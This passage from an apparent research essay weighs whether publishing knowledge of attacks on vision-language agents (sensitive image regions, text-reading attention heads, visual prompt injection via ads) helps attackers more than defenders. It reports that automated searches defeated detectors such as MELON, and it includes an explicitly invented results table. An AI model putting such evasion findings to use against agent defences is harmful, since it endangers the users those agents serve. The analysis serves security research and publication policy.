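The result would be meaningless. SAGA alters pixels without adding any words, so switching off text-reading heads might not hinder it at all. Its success rate measures how often a VLM's caption resembled the attacker's text, whereas the defence's accuracy measures how often an encoder picked the right name from a list. The baselines also differ, since the 7 points are measured against an older attack and the 17 points against no defence. Only part of the 7-point improvement comes from the attention map.

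A fair comparison would use one task and one model and vary what each side knows. If S(a, d) is the attack success rate, with a and d equal to 1 when the attacker and the defender have the published knowledge and 0 when they don't, the effect of publication is:

S(1, 1) − S(0, 0)

Suppose an experiment gave these invented results:

| | Defender without the knowledge | Defender with it |
|---|---|---|
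| Attacker without the knowledge | 20% | 12% |
| Attacker with it | 26% | 23% |

The attack success rate rises by 6 points if only the attacker uses the knowledge and falls by 8 if only the defender does. Publication raises the rate by 3 points, from 20% to 23%, although the sum of the separate effects suggests a 2-point fall, because the attacker also uses the knowledge to get around the new defence. Measuring each side's gain separately can therefore give the wrong answer, even on the same task.

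Some research tests attacks and defences on the same task. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks designed to produce a chosen caption succeeded almost every time on LLaVA with its original encoder. An existing, more robust encoder gave some protection against weak perturbations but largely failed against stronger ones. The paper's own methods suppressed these attacks and still produced good captions. However, the paper compares encoders, not attackers with different knowledge of where the model is sensitive.

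### What publication adds

The debate about whether to publish dangerous findings long predates multimodal agents. After OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 language model over fears of misuse, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed a way to assess such decisions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether attackers could apply it. Publication matters most to attackers who can use a finding but could not have discovered it. Its value to defenders depends partly on whether a fix exists and how hard the fix is to distribute.

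By these criteria, publishing a software flaw is often beneficial, because a vendor can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 publication that showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, where the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. They tentatively conclude that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

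That reason applies less to attacks on agents, because a developer can update the vulnerable model. But no known update removes prompt injection completely, so the comparison with ordinary software flaws is also imperfect.

Other researchers have favoured openness. Rowan Zellers, whose team built and published a fake news generator called Grover, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to understand the threat. Nasr and colleagues accept that others could misuse their attack methods, but consider it more dangerous to leave developers relying on defences that only appear robust. Liu and colleagues judge that the benefit of understanding these encoders better outweighs the risks of publishing. All of them were defending their own decisions to publish, although that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

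Nasr and colleagues also provide a rough measure of what an attacker gains from reading about a defence. The defence MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it still takes the same actions, which would suggest the page is controlling it. An automated search defeated MELON 76% of the time without any details of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and its implementation.

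Publishing the locations of sensitive regions probably helps attackers less. HardPatch finds these regions from the model's answers alone, so an attacker who can query a model doesn't need a published map. Lu and colleagues also describe SceneTAP as planning its misleading text and the text's position together, using a language model instead of information from inside the target.

Attention heads are harder to find independently, because an attacker needs both the weights and a suitable method. Researchers have made the search much easier. For one size of encoder, it took hours with Dyslexify but only 14 seconds with concept localisation. Researchers could defend each paper by saying it adds only a little to the one before, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject that argument. They think researchers should ask what publication policy they would want the whole field to follow.

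The argument therefore fails for a different reason with each kind of knowledge. Knowing the sensitive regions gives attackers a modest benefit, but they can find those regions without help. Text-reading heads are much harder to find without published methods, but nobody has shown that knowing them makes an attack stronger. A test that confirmed Dyslexify's warning would show that it does.

Researchers can also publish a description of a detector and withhold the working version. The working version can be more useful to an attacker, who can check each attempt against it. Nasr and colleagues used this kind of feedback in their search and defeated three of four detectors more than 90% of the time. But they urge researchers to release defences in a form that outsiders can easily test, since their weaknesses may otherwise never be found. Giving trusted testers early access would preserve some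 of that benefit, though fewer people would look for flaws.

### An open model, a closed model and an advertising slot

When a model's weights are public, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output, so a published map or list of attention heads adds little. A company that runs the model can edit it too, but its fix doesn't automatically reach other copies in use. The attackers' advantage comes mostly from the public weights and would remain even if nobody published another paper on localisation.

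An attacker targeting a closed model can query it or use a map of sensitive regions from an open model, but can't inspect its attention heads. The developer can inspect and edit them, then update every user's agent at once. Locating the components involved should therefore help the developer more, although the benefits in complete VLMs have so far been tiny. Large developers may already have made the same discoveries, in which case they gain less from publication. A smaller company that builds an agent on someone else's closed model can't edit the heads, so it has to rely on the vendor and on measures outside the model, such as masking and permissions.

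The argument is weakest for an attacker who controls only an advertising slot. This attacker can't choose a more sensitive part of the screen, and a map of the sensitive regions made on their own copy of the page may not be accurate for another person's screen. If the advertisement comes from an origin unrelated to the user's task, the browser can keep it out of the agent's input, in which case knowing more about the model doesn't help the attacker.
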